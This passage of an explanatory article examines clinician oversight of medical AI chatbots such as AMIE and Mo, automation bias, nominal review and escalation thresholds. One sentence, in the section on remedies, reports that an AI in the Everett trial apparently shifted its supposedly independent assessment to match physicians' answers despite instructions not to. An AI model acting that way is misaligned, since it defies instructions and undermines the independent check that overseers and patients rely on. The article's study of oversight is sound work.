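Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). Its first three suggestions included it in 73 cases, and its first suggestion matched in 55 (56%). The results combine two versions of the system because the team switched underlying models after 50 conversations to reduce delays.

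The 90% figure is probably somewhat too high. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, often because the problem went away by itself, so the final diagnosis was largely the opinion of the treating clinician, who might have read AMIE's list before forming it. AMIE's accuracy was still high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but it tended to be higher among the others, as one would expect if some physicians had followed AMIE's suggestions. The difference was not statistically significant and could have other causes. For example, problems that need no tests may be easier to diagnose.

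AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers withheld from both patient and physician. Internists at the hospital compared these plans with the physicians' own, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, or in the quality of the lists of possible diagnoses, but rated the physicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

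This does not establish that AMIE's plans are as safe as a physician's. With only 98 patients, none of whom seemed to need emergency care, the trial could have missed a considerable difference in how AMIE and physicians handle dangerous cases. Physicians could also examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat, so the trial compared AMIE alone with physicians who could use its work. No group of patients saw a physician without AMIE, so the trial cannot show whether the AI improved anyone's care. The title of Google's announcement suggests that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians, but the evidence for this is surveys and interviews with no such comparison group.

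### A doctor who rates every message

Alan, a French health insurer, tried a less intensive form of supervision. Its members can message a doctor through its app, and in 2024 Alan added Mo, a chatbot built from several LLMs. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) covers three weeks of use.

Patients choose whether to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. If they choose Mo, its messages go straight to them, and a general practitioner then has 15 minutes to rate each one on a four-point scale. The lowest rating hides the message and requires the doctor to take over the conversation, after which Mo cannot resume. Once a chat with Mo is complete, the doctor must read all of it and write to the patient to confirm the advice or add to it.

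Many chats could have ended before the doctor's 15-minute limit for the first message had passed. Mo typically replied within seconds and patients in about a minute, and Mo sent about four messages per conversation (1,265 messages in roughly 300 conversations). Rating the messages may therefore work more like a very fast audit than live supervision, and the doctor's closing message may be the more important safeguard.

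A correction within 15 minutes would still be in time for most emergencies if it reaches the patient. Of the 474 patients offered a chat with Mo, 53 did not respond within 15 minutes, probably because they had stopped watching the screen. Alan's doctors can contact patients directly in urgent cases, which reduces the risk that a patient misses a correction.

The doctors rated 45 of Mo's messages (3.6%) as poor and hid three. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one of 298 completed conversations, but considered none of the conversations dangerous overall. Three takeovers are too few to give a reliable rate, but if the rate were about 1% of conversations, doctors in the hypothetical service would have to take over from the AI 10,000 times a year, or about 27 times a day.

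Mo also had a fairly easy group of patients. It passed 640 of 1,566 conversations (41%) to humans as out of scope because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. The patients in the remaining conversations averaged 32 years old, so the results provide little evidence about older people with several illnesses.

Alan randomly chose which eligible patients to offer Mo, but used the random assignment only to compare patients' experiences. Average satisfaction was 4.58 out of 5 in the group offered Mo and 4.42 in the group that dealt only with doctors. Only about 20% of patients rated their satisfaction. The safety ratings cover only Mo's messages, not those doctors wrote to the other group, so it is unclear whether 3.6% is a high or low share of poor messages for this kind of service.

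Lizée and colleagues write that physician oversight ensured safety, but they support this with the doctors' favourable ratings of Mo, which don't measure how well the oversight worked. The ratings also came from the supervising doctors, so if a doctor overlooked a dangerous omission, the message would have counted as a good one. The study can therefore show only how many problems the doctors noticed.

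### Approving the advice before the patient sees it

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a version of AMIE whose output a physician reviews before release. The AI interviews the patient but leaves all individual advice to the physician, who can read the case later.

Three AI agents run before the physician sees anything. The first, a dialogue agent, starts with broad questions and forms a list of possible diagnoses. It asks further questions to help distinguish between them, then gives the patient a summary to check.

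The second agent is the guardrail, which screens every reply before it goes out. If a reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, the guardrail rewrites it, trying up to three times. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, the system replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities. In the Boston trial, by contrast, AMIE could mention lymphoma to a patient days before the appointment.

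After the interview, a third agent writes a structured note in SOAP, a format familiar to doctors. It covers what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and examination findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). The agent also drafts a message to the patient.

The physician reviews all of this on a screen the team calls the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either approves the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

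Because the review is separate from the interview, no physician has to be available while the patient is typing. But waiting for review is a problem for triage. The team's definition of individual advice includes referrals and other interventions, so telling someone to go to an emergency department would also have to wait for the physician. A real service would need either very fast review or an exception for emergencies. With an exception, the AI would have to recognise the emergency and then deliver its most urgent advice without review.

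### What the reviewers changed

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 scenarios. Patient actors played each scenario three times by text chat, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to avoid giving advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message. More experienced physicians then reviewed each case without knowing whether an AI or a human had handled it, and a separate group of physicians evaluated the results.

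The reviewers accepted guardrailed AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation. The times for full consultations came from an earlier AMIE study in which physicians also worked by text chat, so the saving over an ordinary video visit could be quite different.

Reviewers accepted 56 of the 60 messages, but the evaluators rated only 30 of the 60 decisions (50%) as appropriate, so they did not rate at least 26 of the acceptances as appropriate. In 43.3% of the scenarios, they thought that the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% that there was not enough information. Poor decisions were not specific to cases that an AI had prepared, since at most 40% of the reviewers' decisions on the human clinicians' cases were appropriate.

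The reviewers' edits lowered the quality of guardrailed AMIE's diagnoses in 13 of 60 scenarios (21.7%), raised it in 4 (6.7%), and left it about the same in 43. Edits to the human clinicians' notes raised diagnostic quality more often, in 17% to 20% of the scenarios.

One likely reason is that AMIE's diagnoses left less room for improvement. An automated grader marked its leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% and 63.3% for the two groups of clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression towards the mean, meaning that any change to an unusually good list of diagnoses is more likely to worsen it than improve it.

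They offer several other explanations. The reviewers had no special training for the task. They also worked outside any real clinic, so they and the evaluators may have had different ideas of what a note was for. Some edits served billing or record-keeping instead of diagnosis. The reviewers could not quickly ask the patient a question before deciding. The AI's notes were long, and physicians said in interviews that reading and editing them took considerable effort. The evaluators may also have judged AI-written notes by standards that suit human-written ones.

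The scores may also not reflect some of the reviewers' useful work. Reviewers often added an escalation to a higher level of care, and the team found that they consistently corrected invented or misremembered facts. In one such error, the AI overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Edits also improved follow-up recommendations but generally made the choice of tests worse. The added escalations are the most interesting of these changes for triage, but they help only when the patient needs more urgent care, which a score for diagnostic quality does not measure.

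The team expects its results to be a lower bound on what AI and physicians could achieve together, because training and familiarity should improve performance. That is plausible, but some conditions in a real service would be less favourable. The experiment did not reproduce the pressure of hundreds of waiting cases. Because the reviewers did not know which cases came from an AI, it also could not properly test automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubts.

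The patients were also actors with scripts, so they had the relevant facts ready, whereas Bean and colleagues found that ordinary people often leave out something important. Even under these conditions, guardrailed AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenarios' writers had listed. It still did better than the human clinicians, and Vedadi and colleagues point out that even a good clinician would not ask about every sign. But when the AI doesn't ask an important question, a reviewer reading the transcript has to notice the omission and request a follow-up.

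The team chose the scenarios so that half involved conditions that UK guidance does not expect physician assistants to diagnose or manage independently. The scenarios were therefore not a typical sample of primary care. The study gives good reason to doubt that a physician's edits automatically improve an AI's advice, but its percentages do not show how often edits would help or harm real patients.

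### AI intake followed by a visit

In K Health's hospital services, such as Care Connect, a clinician usually sees the patient after the AI's interview. Vedadi and colleagues note that K Health issues no prescription without explicit physician review. A visit gives the clinician more opportunity to catch mistakes than Mo or guardrailed AMIE does, because a doctor on a video call can ask a question the AI missed or see that the patient is struggling to breathe.

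In 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a comparison of K Health's AI with physicians at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* cites this line of work as evidence that the AI's diagnoses and plans could be useful for intake in virtual urgent care. The researchers analysed visits that had already taken place. The AI combined human-written rules with several machine-learning models that choose among set answers. Because it was not an LLM, its performance is a poor guide to that of newer chatbots.

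The meaning of a comparison between the AI's advice and physicians' decisions depends on whether the physicians had read the advice. If they had, agreement could mean that the AI was right or that they simply followed it, and disagreement would show that they deliberately overruled it. If they had not, the comparison is between two separate opinions and could show which was better, but not how well physicians review an AI's work. To tell these cases apart, a service would have to record when the physician opened the AI's advice and, ideally, what the physician planned to do before reading it.

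In the Boston trial, physicians read AMIE's transcript before 44 visits. Digital Trends reports that they found it helpful in 33 of these and thought it could have changed their approach in 25. In interviews, they said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it checking what the AI had gathered. This could save time and leave more room for discussion, but it could also lead a physician to settle on the AI's account too early, a risk that some of the trial's supervisors raised. The survey of physicians did not measure whether patients were better off as a result.

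### Why the clinician's contribution is still unknown

The researchers reported no serious harm from the AI's advice in about 400 supervised conversations with real patients, 98 with AMIE and 298 with Mo. In the experiment with actors, evaluators rated guardrailed AMIE's work after physician review favourably overall in 68.3% of scenarios, compared with at most 43.3% when a supervised human clinician had done the interview. Most of this advantage probably came from the AI's draft, since the physicians' edits rarely improved AMIE's diagnoses.

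To measure the effect of supervision, researchers would have to compare the AI's advice with and without supervision, and have someone other than the supervisor judge the results. They would also need to include clinicians working without the AI to find out whether supervised AI is better than ordinary care. None of these studies did all of this. In the experiment with actors, some clinicians worked without the AI, but they could not give advice during the interview, so their results do not represent ordinary care.

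| Study | AI without a clinician | Clinician without the AI | AI and clinician together | Who judged the quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | Diagnoses and plans | Not measured | Diagnoses and plans of physicians who could read AMIE's transcript | Physicians who had not supervised that chat |
| Mo | Ratings of its messages | Patients' experience only | Patients' experience only | The supervising doctors |
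| Guardrailed AMIE | Notes and messages before review | Notes and messages before review, by clinicians who could not give advice during the interview | Notes and messages after review | Separate physicians |

The companies behind the systems were also heavily involved in this research. Alphabet, Google's parent, funded both AMIE studies, and most of the researchers who tested Mo worked for Alan, so independent replication would be valuable.

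The guardrailed AMIE experiment comes closest to isolating the reviewer's contribution because it compared the same notes before and after editing. But its clearest results concern diagnoses, and a more or less accurate diagnosis does not always change how urgently a patient needs care. For example, a patient with either appendicitis or a twisted ovary should go to hospital, so confusing the two may not affect triage.

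For the invented service, the benefit of review depends on how many of the AI's 500 missed emergencies the reviewers catch and how many of its 9,500 recognised emergencies they wrongly downgrade. Suppose physicians review every case before release and catch 40% of the misses, or 200 patients. If they also downgrade 2% of the recognised emergencies, 190 other patients lose the urgent care that the AI had correctly recommended, and the net gain is only 10. If they downgrade 3%, 285 patients lose urgent care and review does more harm than good.

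No trial described here measured how often clinician reviewers catch emergencies the AI missed, or how often they wrongly downgrade emergencies it recognised. Researchers could measure both by giving reviewers a realistic workload that includes both kinds of case and counting how many of each they change.

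## Why reviewing clinicians miss errors, and how to tell when review is nominal

Suppose physicians review every case that the invented service's AI does not escalate. If they catch 90% of the 500 missed emergencies, 50 patients still go without timely care, and if they catch 30%, 350 do. In either case, the service could truthfully say that a physician approves all of the AI's advice, but at 30% the review is close to nominal, meaning that it formally takes place but rarely detects or corrects a wrong recommendation.

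### How many planted errors physicians catch

In the experiment most like clinician review before release, Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit every draft before "sending" it. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

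At that rate, reviewers in the hypothetical service would leave about 333 of the 500 missed emergencies uncorrected. The rate is imprecise because it comes from only four errors and 20 physicians, and replying to a message differs somewhat from checking a disposition.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. Its leading diagnosis was right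 in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

After adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the faulty advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from one group missing good advice rather than from harm caused by the errors.

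Physicians do better in some other studies. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes research at MIT in which clinicians were more likely than non-experts to recognise an AI's diagnostic mistakes. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians used an AI's suggestions selectively and made very few harmful edits. One rejected its advice to start a thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a service cannot assume its clinicians will catch errors at the rate found in another study.

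### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice and to overlook problems it did not flag. A reviewer who approves an AI's recommendation of fluids and rest for a patient with appendicitis makes both mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

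| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

Reviewers also tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight pathologists each reviewed 115 cases with an AI's help. In 19 of the 35 missed diagnoses, the AI was wrong too. These 19 shared errors came from only six cases, all with low AI confidence and hard-to-read slides. Pathologists had found the cancer in four of the six when they worked without the AI. So a physician who would spot most emergencies in a random sample of cases may spot far fewer among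 those an AI has already missed.

### Anchoring on a fluent draft

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information received. It can pull a careful reviewer part of the way towards a wrong answer and, unlike automation bias, doesn't require any particular trust in machines.

Researchers often measure it with the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)**

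The weight a person gives to advice can be measured as the share of the distance they move from their initial estimate towards the advice. If a doctor puts a patient's risk of cancer at 10%, the AI says 30% and the doctor settles on 20%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI's advice an average weight of about 0.54. In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. Wrong advice overturned a correct assessment about 7% of the time, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier studies in other medical fields.

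Giving advice the same weight as your own estimate is reasonable if the adviser is about as good as you are and has judged the case independently. But a physician who opens a case and finds a finished note and a message to the patient usually has not made an initial estimate to average with the advice.

References can make a wrong draft even harder to reject. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an LLM-based assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answers. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the citations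 seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, which would make both the answers and their sources look better.

Showing clinicians the AI's explanations does not reliably stop them from missing its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is much easier than doing the task alone. For triage, this suggests showing the reviewer the patient's exact words about when a headache began, which can be checked in seconds, instead of a paragraph on why the AI considers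 the headache benign.

### Rare errors

Reviewers would encounter one missed emergency in every 1,684 of the invented service's non-escalated cases. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. In laboratory experiments, making the target rarer while changing nothing else has raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%. Cancer screening has the same problem. *The message matters* cites an estimate that initial breast screening misses 20% to 40% of cancers, and research on rarity as one cause of expert readers' misses.

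*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People could tell targets from other items about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they required much more evidence before reporting one. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

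Suppose the reviewer's impressions of how dangerous cases look follow a bell curve, and missed emergencies look more dangerous than harmless cases by two standard deviations on average, a clear difference with some overlap. A reviewer who sets the threshold halfway between the two averages catches 84% of the 500 missed emergencies, or about 421, and raises false alarms on 16% of the 841,500 harmless cases, or about 133,500. An equally skilled reviewer who sets the threshold one standard deviation higher catches only 250 emergencies but raises about 19,100 false alarms.

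After months in which nearly every alarm turned out to be false, the higher threshold would feel like good judgement to reviewers, and emergency department managers would welcome it. Telling reviewers to be more vigilant may lower the threshold again, but that would mean about 114,000 false alarms a year.

The laboratory effect may not carry over fully to triage review. The meta-analysis covers visual search, not the reading of medical notes, and smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and triage reviewers seldom find out so quickly. But Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift grew as targets became rarer, and targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials in most of the experiments, compared with 0.06% in the invented service. Errors appeared in more than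 one in five drafts in Biro's study and in half of the cases in Qazi's, so both studies may well overestimate how many errors reviewers would catch in ordinary work.

### Time pressure and the Cigna case

The hypothetical service would need 24 physicians working eight-hour days to complete its 2,307 daily reviews at five minutes each, but only five physicians at one minute each. A manager can therefore cut most of the cost of review by shortening reviews, without reducing the number completed.

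The best-documented example comes from health insurance, not triage. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, handled these reviews. An algorithm checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who could sign off on denials in batches without opening a patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

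Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, and the company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many they had handled. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after patients had received care, so nobody went without treatment because of them.

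That last point is an important difference from triage, where the patient acts on the advice, but the arithmetic still applies. At 1.2 seconds a case, one physician could sign off on all 842,000 of the invented service's non-escalated cases in about seven working weeks. In the formula, *c* would be 1 and *d* would be close to 0. A low number of complaints would also prove little, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

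Pressure can also be much milder. Cigna dashboards allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, according to a later article reproduced by PNHP, an American group that campaigns for public health insurance. Medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in that time. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, people relied more on the AI under a time limit, and when they went wrong, their answers were further from the truth. However, they did not abandon correct answers for wrong advice more often.

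### What the AI did not record

A reviewer who reads only the AI's record can't see what the patient never mentioned or what the summary left out. If one emergency patient in ten never gives the decisive facts, the invented service's AI misses 1,450 emergencies, and 1,000 of those leave no sign of danger in the record. A reviewer who catches 90% of the other 450 finds 405, which is only 28% of all the misses.

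Reviewers also seem to defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education in the era of generative AI. A summary is hard to check on its own, easier with the full transcript, and easier still with a two-minute call to the patient. The services that save the most on review may therefore make their reviewers most dependent on the AI.

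### When clinicians overrule correct advice

Clinicians also reject good advice. Nurses downgraded correct NHS 111 warnings, and physicians' edits made some of guardrailed AMIE's diagnoses worse. When physicians using CORA were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer in 61 of 171 decisions. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists corrected only 35% to 47% of their initial errors after seeing an AI's advice.

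One reason is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine that contradicts one's own judgement. The medical reference service epocrates reports that this aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with high expertise. Doctors may also anchor on their first idea. Sometimes they prefer to do the work themselves. Staff at a large New York health system, for example, used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

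Because of such errors, an AI working alone can outperform a physician who uses it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians who used conventional resources. Later results favour teamwork more. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4 built to compare its own assessment with the physician's and comment on both. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering, and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's main results and 90% in its abstract. Its score was not statistically significantly different from the teams' scores, but it came from only 30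 responses, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

Two newer studies had broadly similar results. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of 101 physicians, access to GPT-5.4 improved their management of cases that generalists had referred to specialists, though some of the physicians never used it. In *RareLens* (2026), physicians did substantially better with the help of a model for rare diseases, but still worse than the model alone.

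An argument reported in Medical Economics goes further and holds that once an AI reliably outperforms physicians, requiring them to check its work will harm patients. It rests partly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments with humans and AI. When humans were better than the AI at a task, combining the two improved results, but when the AI was better, adding a human made results worse.

For triage, the argument holds under a condition that one can write down. Let *w* be the share of correctly recognised emergencies that reviewers wrongly downgrade. Review does more good than harm only if:

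***w* < *d* × (1 − *s*) / *s***

| | Reviewers catch 30% of misses | Reviewers catch 90% of misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI recognises 95% of emergencies | *w* must be below 1.6% | *w* must be below 4.7% |
| AI recognises 99% of emergencies | *w* must be below 0.3% | *w* must be below 0.9% |

As the AI improves, it misses fewer problems for a reviewer to catch and gives more correct warnings that the reviewer could wrongly overrule. A reviewer who used to reduce total errors can therefore start to increase them, even if they review cases the same way as before.

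But the experiments behind the argument mostly let the physician change anything, whereas a service could restrict changes. It could let a single reviewer raise the urgency of a case but require a second clinician, or a conversation with the patient, to lower it. That would lower *w* without changing *d*, but would cause more unnecessary escalations. Average diagnostic scores are also a poor guide here, because a physician who makes many notes slightly worse but stops a few fatal mistakes could lower the average and still save lives.

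### Telling real review from nominal review

Services report how often their clinicians approve the AI's advice, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show that the clinicians are really reviewing it. Of the 842,000 cases the invented AI does not escalate, its advice is dangerously lax in 500. A perfect reviewer would therefore approve 99.94% of the 842,000. A reviewer who catches 30% of the misses would approve 99.98%, and one who never reads anything would approve 100%. A lower approval rate doesn't show real review either, since reviewers may be changing the wording and leaving the disposition alone. This is a practical problem wherever a law gives a service credit for having a clinician in the loop.

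Planted errors are a much better test. The service adds simulated patients to the review queue, attaches advice that is clearly too lax, and counts how many cases the reviewers correct. Real errors are too rare for this. A physician who reviews 100 cases a day would see a missed emergency about once in 17 working days, and it might never be recognized as one. With 50 planted cases, a reviewer who catches 45 has a true catch rate of roughly 79% to 96%, compared with roughly 19% to 44% for one who catches 15, so even a small test can distinguish them.

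Airport screening systems already do something similar by projecting pictures of guns and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage, and American screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a rare letter T among Ls, and found it more often when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a T. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind.

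Both findings affect how such a test should be designed. If a service plants only heart attack cases, its reviewers may get better at finding heart attacks but not meningitis. If it plants many errors, the reviewers will be more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate will be too high. It would be safer to plant a few varied cases throughout the year than to run a test week.

Time per case is easier to measure. A physician who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes for a 1,000-word transcript, so an approval after 20 seconds means that the physician did not read it all. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent over ten minutes on each case, although those cases were difficult and the physicians had to write out their reasoning. A short review time can show that review is nominal, but a long one may only mean that the physician left the case open while doing something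 else.

A service can also check whether its reviewers spend longer on harder cases and change the AI's decision more often in them. It could sort cases by the patient's age, the number of existing illnesses or how much several AI models disagree about the disposition. If neither review time nor the rate of changes rises with difficulty, the reviewers are probably not engaging with the content. The pathology study in which six hard cases produced all the shared errors suggests that careful review matters most in hard cases.

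The most informative comparison is between reviewers who see the AI's disposition and colleagues who read the same transcripts without it. Suppose the first group agrees with the AI in 99% of cases and the second in 88%. The 11-point gap measures how strongly the AI's answer influences the first group. The AI may be right in most of those cases, so a third clinician has to judge the disagreements to determine whether the influence is harmful, ideally knowing what later happened to the patient. Both groups rely on the same record, so to find what it omits, someone has to phone a sample of patients and take the history again.

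*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a related check from real consultations. Some specialists received a chatbot's report on the patient beforehand and others did not, and a classifier could hardly distinguish the two groups' clinical notes. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the AI's assessments wholesale. However, they met their patients, unlike a reviewer working through a queue.

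### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training is the most common proposal, but faulty advice misled the physicians in Qazi's first trial even though they had taken a training course. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

The case for limiting each reviewer's caseload is mostly indirect. Reviewers need time to read transcripts, and the pathologists relied more on the AI when they had to hurry. But extra time does not seem to solve the problem of rare errors. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate it. Real review probably requires a caseload limit, but that limit probably isn't enough by itself.

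Asking clinicians to judge the case before they see the AI's answer has a stronger rationale, because they form their own initial estimate. Earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate it. The physicians who tested CORA all answered first, and still often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's opinion first, and scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. But GPT-4 did well on those cases and the researchers planted no errors, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial therefore doesn't show which order is better for catching mistakes.

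In that study, when physicians entered their answers first, the AI unexpectedly seemed to adjust its supposedly independent assessment to match them, despite instructions not to. A service that wants two independent opinions should keep them separate until both are complete. Even one extra minute per case would add about 14,000 physician hours a year at the hypothetical service, so it might separate the opinions only for a sample of cases. That sample could also serve as the comparison with a second reviewer.

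Directed warnings have the most direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with much the same design as Qazi's, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating from three LLMs of different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

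Warnings of this kind could also help reviewers encounter errors more often. If other models flagged 5% of the invented service's non-escalated cases, and those contained 80% of the missed emergencies, one in every 105 flagged cases would be a missed emergency, compared with one in every 1,684 non-escalated cases overall. Whether real warnings would be that accurate is unknown. The trial's errors were deliberate and clinically significant, so other models may have found them easier to spot than an emergency an AI missed because the patient described it badly. All three models would read the same incomplete description, and a green light on such a case could make the physician less likely to call the patient.

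## How the AI decides to pass a case to a clinician

A warning can alert a reviewer, and it can also determine whether a clinician sees the case at all. In an escalation-only service, a conversation that sets off no trigger ends with the AI's advice. A service in which clinicians review every case still needs triggers to decide which patients hear from a clinician within minutes.

### Where to set the threshold

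Let *p* be the probability that the patient is seriously ill, *C* the cost of an unnecessary escalation and *H* the harm of a missed case.

**Escalating costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and not escalating costs *p* × *H*.**

**So escalate when *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).**

Yamin and colleagues used this rule, with *R* standing for *H*/*C*, to infer how heavily models weigh a missed emergency. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/26, or 3.8%, and 25 of every 26 patients right at the threshold will not have needed escalation. Clinicians who receive these patients may think the system is malfunctioning.

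If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as escalating a patient unnecessarily, the service should escalate when the chance of an emergency is above about 1%. About 1% of the invented service's contacts are emergencies, so a patient it knows nothing about is already close to the threshold. The AI's questions are then useful mainly for finding people whose risk is clearly below average.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* also found this trade-off in practice. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, and in 763 of the 786 errors, the chatbot rated the case as too urgent.

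Limited capacity pushes the threshold up because *C* is not fixed. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model an LLM that can answer a query or send it to a queue of experts. Each referral costs the expert's time and also lengthens the wait for everyone behind it, so the best threshold rises with the queue. When the queue is full, the system cannot refer anyone. (They charge *C* for every referral, including the necessary ones, so their threshold is *C*/*H*. With a ratio of 25, that is 4% instead of 3.8%.)

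Suppose *H* is 100 and *C* is 1 on a quiet morning but 5 on a busy evening. The threshold rises from 1% to 4.8%, so a patient with a 3% risk would see a doctor in the morning but would be told to rest if they came in the evening. This may minimise total harm with the clinicians available, but it would be hard to defend to that patient. A service that is often this busy needs more clinicians or somewhere else to send people.

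### What can trigger an escalation

Services can combine several triggers, and each misses different cases.

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
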